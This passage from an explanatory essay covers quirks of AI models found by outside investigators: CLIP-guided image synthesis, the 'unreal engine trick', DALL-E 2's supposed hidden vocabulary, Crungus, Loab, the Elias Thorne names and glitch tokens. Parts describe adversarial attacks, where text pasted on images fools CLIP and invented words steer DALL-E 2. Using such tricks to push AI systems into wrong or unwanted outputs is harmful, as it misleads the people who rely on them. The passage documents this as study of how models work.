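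The lens also doesn't explain why models treated the emoji as real. Vogel, quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, left this open. Many people falsely remember a seahorse emoji, so models may have learned the mistake from their writing. Or models and people may both have guessed it from the many other sea animals in Unicode. The Unicode Consortium rejected a proposal for a seahorse in 2018. In July 2026, Matt Sephton reported in *Long time no sea* that a Japanese word processor from 1988 did have a seahorse among its built-in pictures. Emojipedia, in *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)*, considers it almost certain that this isn't the one people remember.

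Not every chatbot had the problem. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* found that Gemini and Meta AI answered that there was no such emoji. Both also had information about the blog post on the phenomenon, so they may have looked up the answer. In a later comparison, Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, all five models answered no, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A model that answers no doesn't need to produce the emoji, so its reply doesn't show what would happen if it tried.

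## Making pictures with CLIP

CLIP is a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. OpenAI released it on 5 January 2021 as a tool for classifying images, and within a day artists and programmers were using it to make pictures. Like the users of the logit lens, they had the model's weights, which they used to run a search like DeepDream's for pictures that fit a given sentence. The results revealed some of what CLIP had learned from the internet, but they also depended on a second network and on the details of the search.

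### How CLIP compares pictures and texts

CLIP consists of two networks, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained together. One turns an image into an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

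It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

To train CLIP, OpenAI collected 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. At each training step, the program took 32,768 of these pairs and scored every image against every text, about a billion combinations. It then adjusted CLIP's weights to raise the scores of the true pairs and lower all the others. This taught CLIP to match images with text, but not to write captions or draw pictures.

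To classify a photograph, a user supplies captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the one CLIP scores highest. CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly this way, without training on any of ImageNet's labelled examples. OpenAI's announcement presented CLIP as a cheaper and more flexible classifier. At the same time, OpenAI announced DALL-E, which did generate pictures from text, but kept its weights private.

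### Who turned it into an image generator

Ryan Murdock, who posted as @advadnoun, and Mario Klingemann were among the first people to make pictures with CLIP, according to Charlie Snell's *Alien Dreams* (2021), a history of the art scene that followed. They connected CLIP to existing image generators and searched for pictures that CLIP scored as a good match for a sentence. *text to image generation* (2021), which reproduces the instructions for an early program of this kind, credits Klingemann with the idea of starting the search from an existing picture.

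A couple of weeks later Murdock released the code for The Big Sleep, which used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. With CLIP as a guide, it could produce rough versions of things outside ImageNet's categories, such as "a face like an M.C. Escher drawing".

Katherine Crowson, who posted as @RiversHaveWings, combined CLIP with VQGAN, a generator that researchers at Heidelberg University had published in December 2020. Her method became public in April 2021. In *VQGAN-CLIP*, Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) credit her with the idea and say that Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time but didn't release it. Murdock declined their invitation to co-author the paper. Stochastic Labs, an arts residency, credits him with originating the combination in its biography of him, *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)*.

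Crowson's paper cites two of Murdock's Twitter posts about VQGAN. They date from 4 and 6 March 2021, according to the ID numbers in their URLs, which encode the time of posting. Murdock was therefore experimenting with VQGAN about a month before Crowson's method became public. This doesn't show who had the idea first, because Crowson may also have started well before April.

The post of 6 March mentions a larger version of CLIP whose weights OpenAI had released only two days earlier. In *multimodal neurons*, the post that accompanied the release, OpenAI hoped that "further community exploration" would help people understand such models. Murdock and Crowson both had considerable machine-learning skill, so they were outsiders mainly because they hadn't helped build CLIP.

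### The search, step by step

The program looks for the latent vector z whose picture best matches the text:

z* = arg max cos(I(G(z)), T(text)), over latent vectors z

Here G is the generator, and I and T are CLIP's image and text encoders. All their weights stay fixed. The search usually starts from random values. At each step the generator makes a picture from z, CLIP scores it against the text, and the program computes how the score would change with each entry of z:

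∂score/∂z = ∂score/∂picture · ∂picture/∂z

The first factor comes from CLIP and describes how to change each pixel to raise the score. The second comes from the generator and describes how each entry of z affects each pixel. The program then adjusts z and repeats, as DeepDream does with pixels. Crowson and colleagues used 400 steps.

VQGAN's latent vector z is a grid of small vectors. Before generating an image, VQGAN replaces each of these with the nearest entry in a fixed list called the codebook. A tiny change to z usually leaves the nearest entries the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual solution, also used to train VQGAN itself, is to pass the gradient back as if there had been no replacement.

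The full method minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = average of θₖ² over the altered copies + α · average of zᵢ²

θₖ is the angle between the text's embedding and that of the k-th altered copy of the picture, so a smaller angle means a better match. The second part penalises large entries in z, with a weight α that shrinks during the search. Crowson and colleagues added it because pictures often contained patches of unwanted texture.

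### Why the search needs altered copies

A high CLIP score doesn't guarantee that a picture matches the text. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) started with a BigGAN picture of a dog and adjusted it to raise its score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, in slightly different colours. They also raised a photograph's score sharply with changes too small to notice. Such adversarial images contain patterns that affect CLIP but mean nothing to a person.

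The remedy is to average the scores of many randomly cropped and altered copies of the picture. Like DeepDream's random shifts, this does little to reinforce patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, whereas most crops of a cat still show part of a cat. Suppose a pattern raises the score by 0.2 in only one copy out of 32, while a cat's face raises it by 0.1 in all of them. The pattern then adds about 0.006 to the average, compared with 0.1 for the face.

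When Liu and colleagues averaged over copies with random colours, positions, sizes and missing patches, the dog soon turned into a white cat. The ordinary score rose about as much as in the failed search, so that score alone couldn't distinguish the two searches. Random crops suit CLIP particularly well because OpenAI also cropped its training images at random.

Crowson and colleagues give a different reason for the copies: the gradient from a single picture is very noisy. When they tried the alterations one at a time, shifting and rotating the copies reduced clutter and duplicate objects, changing the perspective made scenes look more consistently three-dimensional, and adding noise separated the foreground from the background. They illustrated each effect with a single prompt and judged it by eye.

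### Style words

In spring 2021 @jbustter, a user of the Discord chat server run by the research group EleutherAI, found that adding "rendered in unreal engine" to a prompt made the pictures look much more realistic. Unreal Engine is software for making 3D video games. When arankomatsuzaki (2021) described the effect on Twitter on 31 May, people were already calling it the "unreal engine trick".

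Snell suggests that CLIP's training data included many video-game images with this phrase in their captions. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI hasn't published the data. But OpenAI trained both encoders from scratch on pairs of images and texts, so whatever CLIP associates with the phrase must come from those pairs. The texts didn't have to contain the exact phrase, since CLIP could have combined what it had learned about "rendered" and "engine".

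Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, ran a test that also fits this explanation. Willison (2021) reports that she tried various additions to a prompt about sheep on a green hillside. Praise such as "amazing awesome and epic" helped, but "ultra high definition free desktop wallpaper" had the biggest effect. Websites use such wording for glossy landscape photographs, although it describes neither sheep nor an artistic style. The test is weak evidence, though, because it used variations of only one prompt.

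OpenAI already knew that wording mattered for classification. Radford and colleagues found that describing each class with a phrase like "A photo of a dog" instead of just its name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. They attributed this to the training texts, which were usually full sentences. The artists discovered that a phrase about software or a type of web page could change the whole look of a picture. According to Crowson and colleagues, users strongly preferred to reword their prompts rather than improve the algorithm.

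As with DeepDream's dogs, comparing models trained on different data is a stronger test. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) did this with celebrities' names in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* They adjusted pixels directly, without a generator, to produce pictures that matched each name, then ran the pictures through a filter for sexual content. With OpenAI's model, the filter flagged 94 of 100 pictures for one actress's name. Flagged pictures were much rarer overall with a model of the same design trained on LAION-2B, a public dataset, but more common again with one trained on LAION-400M, in which other researchers had already found explicit images. These differences most likely come from the training data.

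### Pictures that spell out the prompt

CLIP-guided pictures often had the prompt written in them. For instance, the prompt "peas" could produce the word as well as the vegetable. CLIP can recognise written words, as OpenAI had reported in January, so it gives a higher score to pictures containing the right letters.

On 4 March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of single units in CLIP's image encoder. They examined the units using feature visualization and the photographs that activated each one most. One unit responded to spiders, to Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". The team called these units multimodal neurons because each responds to the same idea in different forms.

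This suggested a way to fool the classifier. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes CLIP mistaking an apple for an iPod because of a handwritten note, and a poodle for a piggy bank because of dollar signs on the picture. In another example, from Goh and colleagues, the word "iPod" appeared eight times over a picture of a meerkat. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The test made CLIP choose one label from a list, so it may still have had information about the animal. People experimenting with CLIP soon reported that more careful captions made such errors much less common.

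The artists' pictures and OpenAI's tests both depend on CLIP's ability to recognise writing, but there is no sign that one led to the other. Although The Big Sleep was already public when OpenAI's article appeared, the article credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to recognise writing and with proposing the tests.

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) used Crowson's code to study whether CLIP's handling of written words could be separated from its recognition of objects. They trained two matrices that project CLIP's embeddings into a smaller space. One keeps only information about spelling, and the other keeps the rest. They then ran the search with the projected embeddings, using 1,000 English words and 1,000 random strings of letters as prompts.

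Text-recognition software checked the pictures for large lettering that shared at least two letters with the prompt. Judging from the reported differences, it found such lettering in roughly 30% of pictures made with ordinary CLIP, 55% of those made with the spelling projection and almost none of those made with the other projection. Random strings were more likely than real words to appear as writing.

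The projection that removes spelling also reduced the effect of misleading labels. On 180 photographs of objects with the wrong word attached, CLIP identified the object 49.4% of the time without the projection and 77.2% with it. However, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 57% to 50%. Since the same projection removed writing from the pictures and weakened the influence of the labels, both probably depend on the same information in CLIP.

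### From notebook to conference paper

Crowson and colleagues presented VQGAN-CLIP at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022, more than a year after the method became public. By then, people had used it more than 10 million times through commercial websites. Their paper lists four contributions: high visual quality, a close match between text and picture, no need for further training, and "the value of open development and research".

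The team asked people to rate how well pictures matched 12 prompts, from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6. minDALL-E, an independent imitation of DALL-E, averaged 2.7, and two versions of OpenAI's GLIDE averaged 2.3 and 3.3. The comparison favoured the rival systems in one respect, because the team chose the best of five pictures from each of them but used VQGAN-CLIP's first attempt. But the team also chose the prompts, drawing on its experience with these models.

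The paper concludes that the method outperforms DALL-E and GLIDE, but its evidence doesn't fully support that claim. The comparison used public versions with 1.3 billion weights or fewer, because OpenAI had refused the team access to the full models, which had 12 billion and 5 billion weights respectively.

VQGAN-CLIP was also slow, because it ran a new search for every picture. On a V100, a powerful graphics card, it took about 188 seconds, compared with 16 for minDALL-E and 10 for GLIDE. The paper says VQGAN-CLIP can make a picture in under three minutes on Google's free notebook service, but the paper's own timings show almost 16 minutes on the K80, the card it recommends to people with free accounts.

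### Whether the pictures show how CLIP "thinks"

Much of the appearance of The Big Sleep's pictures came from the generator, although Snell wrote that in them "we are literally seeing how CLIP interprets words". According to *CLIP Art*, CLIP-guided pictures made with BigGAN tended to look impressionist, while those made with VQGAN looked more abstract and cubist.

Parts of a picture can also be missing because of the generator. When Liu and colleagues asked for an elephant on top of a roof, BigGAN produced one with no trunk, and the roof was unrecognisable. They then had BigGAN make the elephant and the background as two images, which the search adjusted together, and the result was much clearer. CLIP could therefore guide the search to the combination even though BigGAN couldn't draw it as one image.

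If the generator, search settings and random starting point stay the same and only the prompt changes, any difference between the pictures must start with CLIP's embedding of the text. Comparisons between prompts, such as the unreal engine trick, are therefore better evidence about CLIP than the style of any single picture.

Removing the generator gives a more direct view of CLIP, though not a neutral one. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), researchers adjusted pixels directly to match a text, and with ordinary CLIP the result was mostly noise. This noise also scores well, so if such pictures show how CLIP represents a word, the noise is at least as good evidence as a recognisable picture.

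Kazemi and colleagues got recognisable pictures from ordinary CLIP, including a panda as a mad scientist mixing chemicals, by averaging over altered copies of the image and penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. These pictures are good evidence that CLIP itself holds a lot of information about how things look and can combine it in new ways. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) also describes making pictures with models not built to generate them, and it cites the open-source experiments with CLIP and GANs as earlier work.

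Even without a generator, the search can add things that aren't in the prompt. In three attempts, the prompt "A beautiful landscape" led to pictures that the filter flagged as sexual. Kazemi and colleagues found that the 20 words closest to the prompt's embedding were all harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", but the words closest to the finished picture's embedding included obscenities.

A search for the highest score can also exaggerate a bias. Kazemi and colleagues made 100 pictures for "A successful student in university", and another version of CLIP classified 98% of them as showing a man. Nearly every search could produce a man even if pictures of men scored only slightly higher than pictures of women, so the result suggests the direction of CLIP's bias but not its size. Kazemi and colleagues also warn that such biases may not appear when people use CLIP for tasks other than generating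 pictures.

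## Invented words and recurring figures

By the summer of 2022, people who couldn't program could use image generators, and some typed in invented words or asked for the opposite of something. A few of these prompts repeatedly produced the same subject. The observations have mostly held up better than the first explanations. In 2026, users noticed something similar in chatbots, which kept telling stories about a man called Elias Thorne.

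### Crungus

On 18 June 2022 Guy Kelly, a comedian and voice actor, posted pictures of a monstrous, hairy humanoid that DALL-E mini had generated from the word "Crungus". DALL-E mini, later renamed Craiyon, was a free image generator that OpenAI had no part in. Kelly thought he had made the word up, and TweakTown's *AI creates images of new horrifying demon* reports that he asked his followers whether anyone could explain the result. Many of them tried the word and got similar monsters, so the observation is fairly reliable, although nobody seems to have published a count.

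The program's design probably made the "Crungus" monsters look more alike than they were. According to *Text-to-Image Goes Viral*, the program generated a batch of pictures, used CLIP to rank them by how well they matched the text, and showed only the top nine.

One early theory traced "Crungus" to Krampus, the horned figure of Alpine folklore, but the prompt "Krampus" produced different pictures. The generator was therefore probably not just treating "Crungus" as a misspelling, though it could still have combined associations from several similar words. Kelly wondered whether the ending "-rungus" suggested something like an orc, a guess that is close to how such models process unfamiliar words.

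### How a model handles a word it has never seen

Many models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair in a large sample of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while an invented word breaks into pieces that also occur in real words. During training, the model learns which pictures tend to go with those pieces and their combinations.

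The text encoder turns any string into an embedding, and no embedding is reserved for "unknown word". The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* makes this point about OpenAI's generator DALL-E 2, which had no way to flag a prompt as unintelligible, so it always produced a picture. The same string gives the same embedding every time. Only the random starting noise changes between pictures, so a nonsense word can produce consistent pictures for the same reason "bird" does.

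### The hidden vocabulary of DALL-E 2

When a prompt called for writing in the picture, DALL-E 2 usually produced gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) claimed that this gibberish came from a vocabulary the model had developed. They were computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, but as outsiders to OpenAI they could only send prompts and look at the pictures.

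Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis gave DALL-E 2 the prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", then used the gibberish in the resulting picture as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds. They suggested that the farmers might be talking about birds that interfered with their vegetables. Repeating the procedure gave them "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which seemed to mean bugs. When they joined the bird and bug phrases with "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs.

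Daras and Dimakis report that the bug phrase produced bugs or pests in only about half of the pictures, and that the bird phrase sometimes produced flying insects when the prompt also specified a style. They write that finding a reliable phrase took "a lot of experimentation", but they don't say how many phrases they tried or how many pictures they made with each.

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the non-profit 80,000 Hours according to The Independent, argued that words in a real language should keep their meaning in more complex prompts. Hilton added "3D render" to the bug phrase and got sea creatures and rocks, according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*. Hilton's best guess was random chance, or possibly that the bird phrase looked like a Latin species name. The failed test counts against a vocabulary with fixed meanings, but it used a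 phrase that Daras and Dimakis had already called unreliable. Chance could explain why one of the phrases tried happened to work well, but not why the bird phrase kept producing birds.

The separate claim about the writing in the pictures is much weaker. In a Twitter thread, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2022) accepted that the bird phrase worked but called its connection to DALL-E's written text spurious, because the model wrote different strings each time. Daras and Dimakis didn't run a controlled test, which would have used many strings copied from pictures about vegetables and many from pictures about another subject, such as trains, as prompts and compared how often each set produced pictures of vegetables. They could also have made almost any result fit the farmers' conversation, since farmers might equally well discuss tractors or rain.

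### Nonsense built to order

The philosopher Raphaël Millière proposed a more ordinary explanation for the birds in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022). He noted that CLIP's tokenizer gives "Apoploe" the same first piece as Apodidae, the family of swifts, and that another piece matches the start of Ploceidae, the family of weaver birds. These shared pieces may have moved the phrase's embedding towards birds. This explanation is compatible with Daras and Dimakis's own guess that the embedding was close to that of "bird".

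Millière then chose a subject first and built a word for it. For birds, he combined parts of the Italian *uccelli*, French *oiseaux*, German *Vögel* and Spanish *pájaros* into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 produced birds. He did the same for subjects including rabbits, cliffs and firefighters. This is better evidence than a phrase found by searching, because he decided what the pictures should show before seeing them. He showed unselected samples for many of the words, but only a few pictures of each, and gave no success rates.

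Some invented words worked even though the pieces of real words in them didn't match the tokenizer's divisions, so the effect can't be explained only by whole tokens carrying meanings. Other words contained no recognisable parts, and their general look was apparently enough. "Vacyloraxin" produced pictures associated with medicines, and "Woldenbüchel" produced a German or Austrian-looking village.

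Millière also tried some words on DALL-E mini, which had different training data and probably split the words differently:

| Made-up word | Intended subject | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | butterfly | butterflies | butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | butterfly | butterflies | mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | birds | birds | houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | lizard | lizards | houses |

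These failures suggest that the associations depend on the particular model. Millière's alternative explanation is that the last two words look French, as did the houses. This is plausible, but like the explanation of the farmers' birds, it is an interpretation made after seeing the result. He didn't test "Crungus", but his experiments show that DALL-E mini could respond consistently to the look of an invented word, so Kelly's guess about the ending is reasonable.

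### Loab

The artist Steph Maj Swanson, who posts as Supercomposite, came across Loab in April 2022 and published the story that September. Swanson was using negative prompt weights to get pictures as unlike the prompt as possible, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* The prompt "Brando" with a negative weight produced a logo with a skyline and the letters "DIGITA PNTICS". Swanson wondered whether the opposite of the logo would be Marlon Brando, and typed in a description of the logo with a negative weight. The resulting pictures all showed Loab, a sad older woman with red cheeks.

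Swanson never named the software, so the exact calculation is unknown. But suppose the program represents a prompt by an embedding e, and a weight of −1 steers the picture towards −e. Then −e is as definite a target as e, and using it repeatedly will tend to produce similar pictures. Reversing −e would lead back to Brando, since −(−e) = e. But Swanson reversed the embedding of a new text describing the logo, and there was no reason to expect the result to be near Brando.

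Swanson then made hundreds of pictures by combining the woman's picture with others, and reported that the woman persisted through many generations and that some results were extremely gory. Swanson proposed that the woman was "adjacent to extremely gory and macabre imagery" in the model. The woman's persistence is weak evidence of anything unusual, because these pictures used her face, or pictures descended from it, as input. Swanson also reported that the woman appeared consistently in a version of Stable Diffusion by Justin Pinkney, who had earlier swapped layers between face generators. This is weak evidence too, because that program also took a picture as its prompt and so didn't produce her independently.

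The gore is more interesting, but Swanson's account lacks a comparison. Swanson could have combined the same pictures with portraits of other unhappy-looking women and counted the gory results for each. Without that test, the gore might come from the sad expression, the other pictures or Swanson's choice of which results to develop and post. Nobody else could run the test on the original software without knowing which software it was. Swanson never claimed that Loab was literally haunted, and a 2023 talk by Swanson, *What I Learned from Loab*, presented her as an AI-generated character and a starting point for creative work.

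### How many samples a claim of consistency needs

If all n pictures from a prompt show the same thing, the rate at which the prompt produces it could still be well below 100%. With 95% confidence, the lowest rate compatible with the result is

lowest rate = 0.05^(1/n)

If four out of four pictures match, the true match rate could still be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. With nine out of nine, it could be as low as 72%. Showing that the rate is at least 95% takes 59 matches out of 59. This calculation assumes independent, unselected pictures, so it doesn't apply to DALL-E mini's top nine.

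Someone who searches through many prompts is also likely to find one that works, even if few do. Suppose that each random string has a 5% chance of giving pictures that look consistent and meaningful. Someone who tries 40 strings has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of finding at least one. Making more pictures with that string will confirm that it works, but won't show that such strings are common or that the model has a vocabulary. To test that, a researcher needs to choose a sample of strings in advance and count the failures.

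### Elias Thorne

In 2026, the software engineer Daniel May noticed that several chatbots responded to "tell me a story" with similar tales of lighthouses, clockmakers and explorers, often featuring a character named Elias Thorne. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, May tried only a few chatbots but also checked Google Trends, where searches for the name had begun in late 2025. May also found the name on Amazon, as the supposed author of books ranging from cancer handbooks to a guide to YouTube.

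Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, measured the repetition. They gave four models five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each, and collected 20,000 stories. "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of them and "lighthouse" in 51.2%, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 common words. The sample is large enough that chance would shift the figure for "Elias" by less than a percentage point. But it is an average over models that behaved very differently, as their counts per million words show:

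| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B | Recent novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 3 |
| Mara | 48 | under 1 | 10,718 | 85 | 4 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,958 | 6 |

The character Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories. Claude used the name only about three times as often as novelists do, though 56% of its stories had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The popular claim that all chatbots keep writing about the same man is therefore wrong for these models, although they do all write about lighthouses.

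Hamilton and Mimno recorded only first names, so they can't say how often Elias was called Thorne. The surname appears with a different first name in *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026). When Brzozowski and Chung gave 30 prompts for a fictional expert to the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, 93% of the replies included "Aris Thorne". With so few prompts, the underlying rate could be between about 78% and 99%. They also credit earlier informal observers, including one who had advised writers to ban "Chen, Marcus, and Sarah" from AI-assisted work.

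Press reports overstated the finding. Prada (2026) wrote in *The Strange Case of Elias Thorne* that Elias the lighthouse keeper appeared in nearly two-thirds of the stories, but that figure, 66.6%, is for stories with some combination of "Elias", "lighthouse" and "keeper".

### Where the names come from

The frequency of these names in the training data doesn't fully explain how often the models use them. In the training data of OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes, "Elias" occurs about four times per million words in web fiction. It occurs 53 times per million in the stories used for post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful chatbot, and 893 times per million in the stories OLMo writes.

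One explanation is that post-training narrows a model's output. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, review evidence that the people who rate answers for training prefer familiar ones, and that training on such preferences greatly reduces variety. A simple model of the narrowing is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, with γ above 1

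A small initial preference for a name can lead a model to choose it most of the time. Suppose a model chooses among ten names, and one is twice as likely as each of the others. Its probability is 2/11, or 18%. With γ = 4, it becomes 16 times as likely as each of the others, and its probability rises to 16/25, or 64%.

OLMo's three names fit this pattern surprisingly well. Per million words, Elara, Elias and Mara occur 108, 53 and 22 times in its post-training stories, and 6,626, 893 and 85 times in its output. A γ of about 2.7 roughly reproduces both gaps between the names in the output. But three names are a very small sample, and the professions don't fit. "Mayor" is more common than "keeper" in the same training stories, but much less common in OLMo's output.

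The other main explanation is that models learn from other models' text. Hamilton told 404 Media that 166 of the million ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, a public dataset, contain "Elias". Hamilton argued that models trained on WildChat picked up the style, and that developers then used those models to generate newer training data, "like a virus". This would explain how different companies' models came to write about lighthouses, but not how such a rare name became so common or why GPT prefers Mara. The two explanations work better together, with shared data supplying the names and images and each company's training making different ones more common.

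An experiment by Mozo Quesada and colleagues supports the claim about narrowing. They generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and measured the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name. It averaged 7.3%, as if each model chose from only about 14 equally common names. When they banned the usual names, the models began to repeat others, so the problem extends beyond a few contaminated stories about Elias. A program that tracked the names already used and chose among the model's suggestions accordingly reduced the chance to 0.4%.

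Hamilton and Mimno also speculate that training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content favours harmless figures such as lighthouse keepers. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named Elias Thorne* reports this as a theory, while Prada presents the effect as fact. Hamilton and Mimno left it to future work, but they identified the 3,053 post-training stories (3.8% of the total) that contain any of the 11 words. Because OLMo's data is public, someone could retrain the model without those stories and see whether Elara and the lighthouses disappear from its stories.

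## Glitch tokens

An invented word like "Crungus" has no token of its own, so a model has to interpret it from familiar pieces. In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", that did have their own tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary but that the model seemed unable to repeat (the space at the front is part of the token). People soon called them glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins were scholars in the MATS training programme, so they were partly outsiders and partly insiders. They had no access to GPT-3's internals, but could examine an open model that used the same vocabulary.

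### Strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins discovered glitch tokens by accident while trying to adapt feature visualization to language models. They were searching for the prompt that makes a chosen output most likely. Tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so they adjusted embeddings instead and tried to keep them close to those of real tokens.

To see how the token embeddings of the open model GPT-J were arranged, they sorted them into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. The same few odd strings kept appearing, whatever the cluster was about. These strings were among the tokens closest to the average of all the embeddings. They found little explanation in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute".

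They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, with the temperature set to 0 so that it always chose the highest-scoring token. It repeated most of them without a problem, and a second round of tests with ChatGPT narrowed the rest to 374 suspected glitch tokens. The pair classed 241 of these as merely confusing, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". The other 133 had stranger effects.

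Some replies were evasive, such as "I can't hear you". Others were unrelated to the token, as when ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". GPT-3 answered a request to repeat "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk", and in other cases it spelled out nonsense words letter by letter. A few prompts gave varying replies even at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several tokens had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model chose.

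### How a tokenizer is built

Developers usually build a language model's vocabulary before they train the model, and often from a smaller collection of text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) identifies this separation as the source of glitch tokens.

Suppose byte-pair encoding starts on a sample that contains "fan" six times and "fun" three times. The pairs "f" + "a" and "a" + "n" each occur six times, so the program picks one of them, say "fa", and adds it to the vocabulary. The most common pair is now "fa" + "n", which gives the token "fan". GPT-2's vocabulary comes from 50,000 such merges.

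Any string that is common enough in the sample gets a token, whether or not it is a word. The fragments merged to form it also stay in the vocabulary, even if they are no longer used. After the second merge, the tokenizer turns every "fan" in the sample into a single token, so the token "fa" no longer occurs there.

The text used to build GPT-2's vocabulary evidently included a lot of material from Reddit. Members of the forum r/counting count upwards together, one number per comment. Willison notes that the user davidjl123 had made 163,477 posts there, and " davidjl" became a token. SolidGoldMagikarp was another prolific counter. Comments that contain only a number teach a model little about language, so the text used to train later models probably left most of them out. Those models then had tokens for usernames that seldom or never appeared in their training text.

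### Why an unused token misbehaves

At each training step, the program updates a token's embedding roughly as follows:

new embedding = (1 − ηλ) · old embedding − η · gradient

Here η is the step size and λ is the weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly. If the token isn't in the current text, its gradient is zero, so the embedding of a token that never appears starts at random values and only shrinks. With ηλ at 0.00001, for example, it shrinks to 5% of its original length after 300,000 steps. Training never adjusted the later layers to handle such a vector. The word that replaces the token, such as "distribute", probably reveals little more than which familiar vector the untrained one resembles.

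This doesn't yet explain why the model avoids printing the string, which a reader of the original post traced to the output matrix. For every token in the vocabulary, training computes how the model's error changes with that token's score:

- probability − 1, if the token came next in the text
- probability, if it did not

At every step, training lowers the score of a token that never comes next, until the model almost never chooses it. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output, so lowering these scores also changes the embeddings. The reader warned that patterns in GPT-2's embeddings might therefore not apply to GPT-3.

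Another reader's experiment supports the idea that such a token has almost no content. When asked to repeat "2+5=ertodd" exactly, ChatGPT wrote "2+5=7", and when asked to repeat a line about a "Mechdragon from New Orleans", it wrote "a person from New Orleans". In both cases it filled the position from context, as if the token were a blank. Some Japanese tokens disappeared from the reply.

### What the people behind the names knew

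Rumbelow and Watkins had suggested that the tokens came from web pages that developers later excluded from training, but they didn't know which pages. A reader found the link to r/counting in a public code repository that listed the forum's top counters, including SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan. A member of the forum later made a detailed video about the link. The creator of TPPStreamerBot joined the discussion and explained that the bot had automatically reposted messages from the person who ran Twitch Plays Pokémon, a game played jointly by its online audience.

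Other tokens came from Minecraft logs, modifications of the game Kerbal Space Program and the code of an online shop. Several Japanese tokens came from a mobile game, Puzzle & Dragons. One of its players explained an obscure group of tokens that made up the Japanese for "thirty-one". The ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins, known for its 31 flavours, had once sponsored a dungeon in the Japanese version of the game.

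The glitch tokens " gmaxwell" and " petertodd" match the usernames of Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell and his friend Peter Todd. Maxwell suggested that early data had included spam harassing them both, and that OpenAI had removed it after a model repeated the abuse. This explanation held up less well. A critic replied that OpenAI had prepared its early data far too casually for that, and that ChatGPT could describe both men well.

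Maxwell then proposed that Reddit, or a general spam filter, had removed the comments without targeting the two names. This is more plausible, but nobody has produced the missing text. Still, it seems unlikely that two friends' names ended up on the list independently.

### Testing the explanation on many models

Sander Land and Max Bartolo, who worked at the AI company Cohere, turned the search for glitch tokens into an automatic procedure. They first set aside tokens that ordinary text can never produce. Then they ranked the rest by how poorly trained they appeared to be. In a model with separate input and output matrices, they used the length of the input embedding, since weight decay shrinks the embeddings of unused tokens. In a model with a single matrix, they compared each token's vector w with u, the average vector of tokens known to be unused:

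distance = 1 − cos(w, u)

Unused tokens all receive nearly the same downward push, so their vectors end up pointing in a similar direction and this distance is small.

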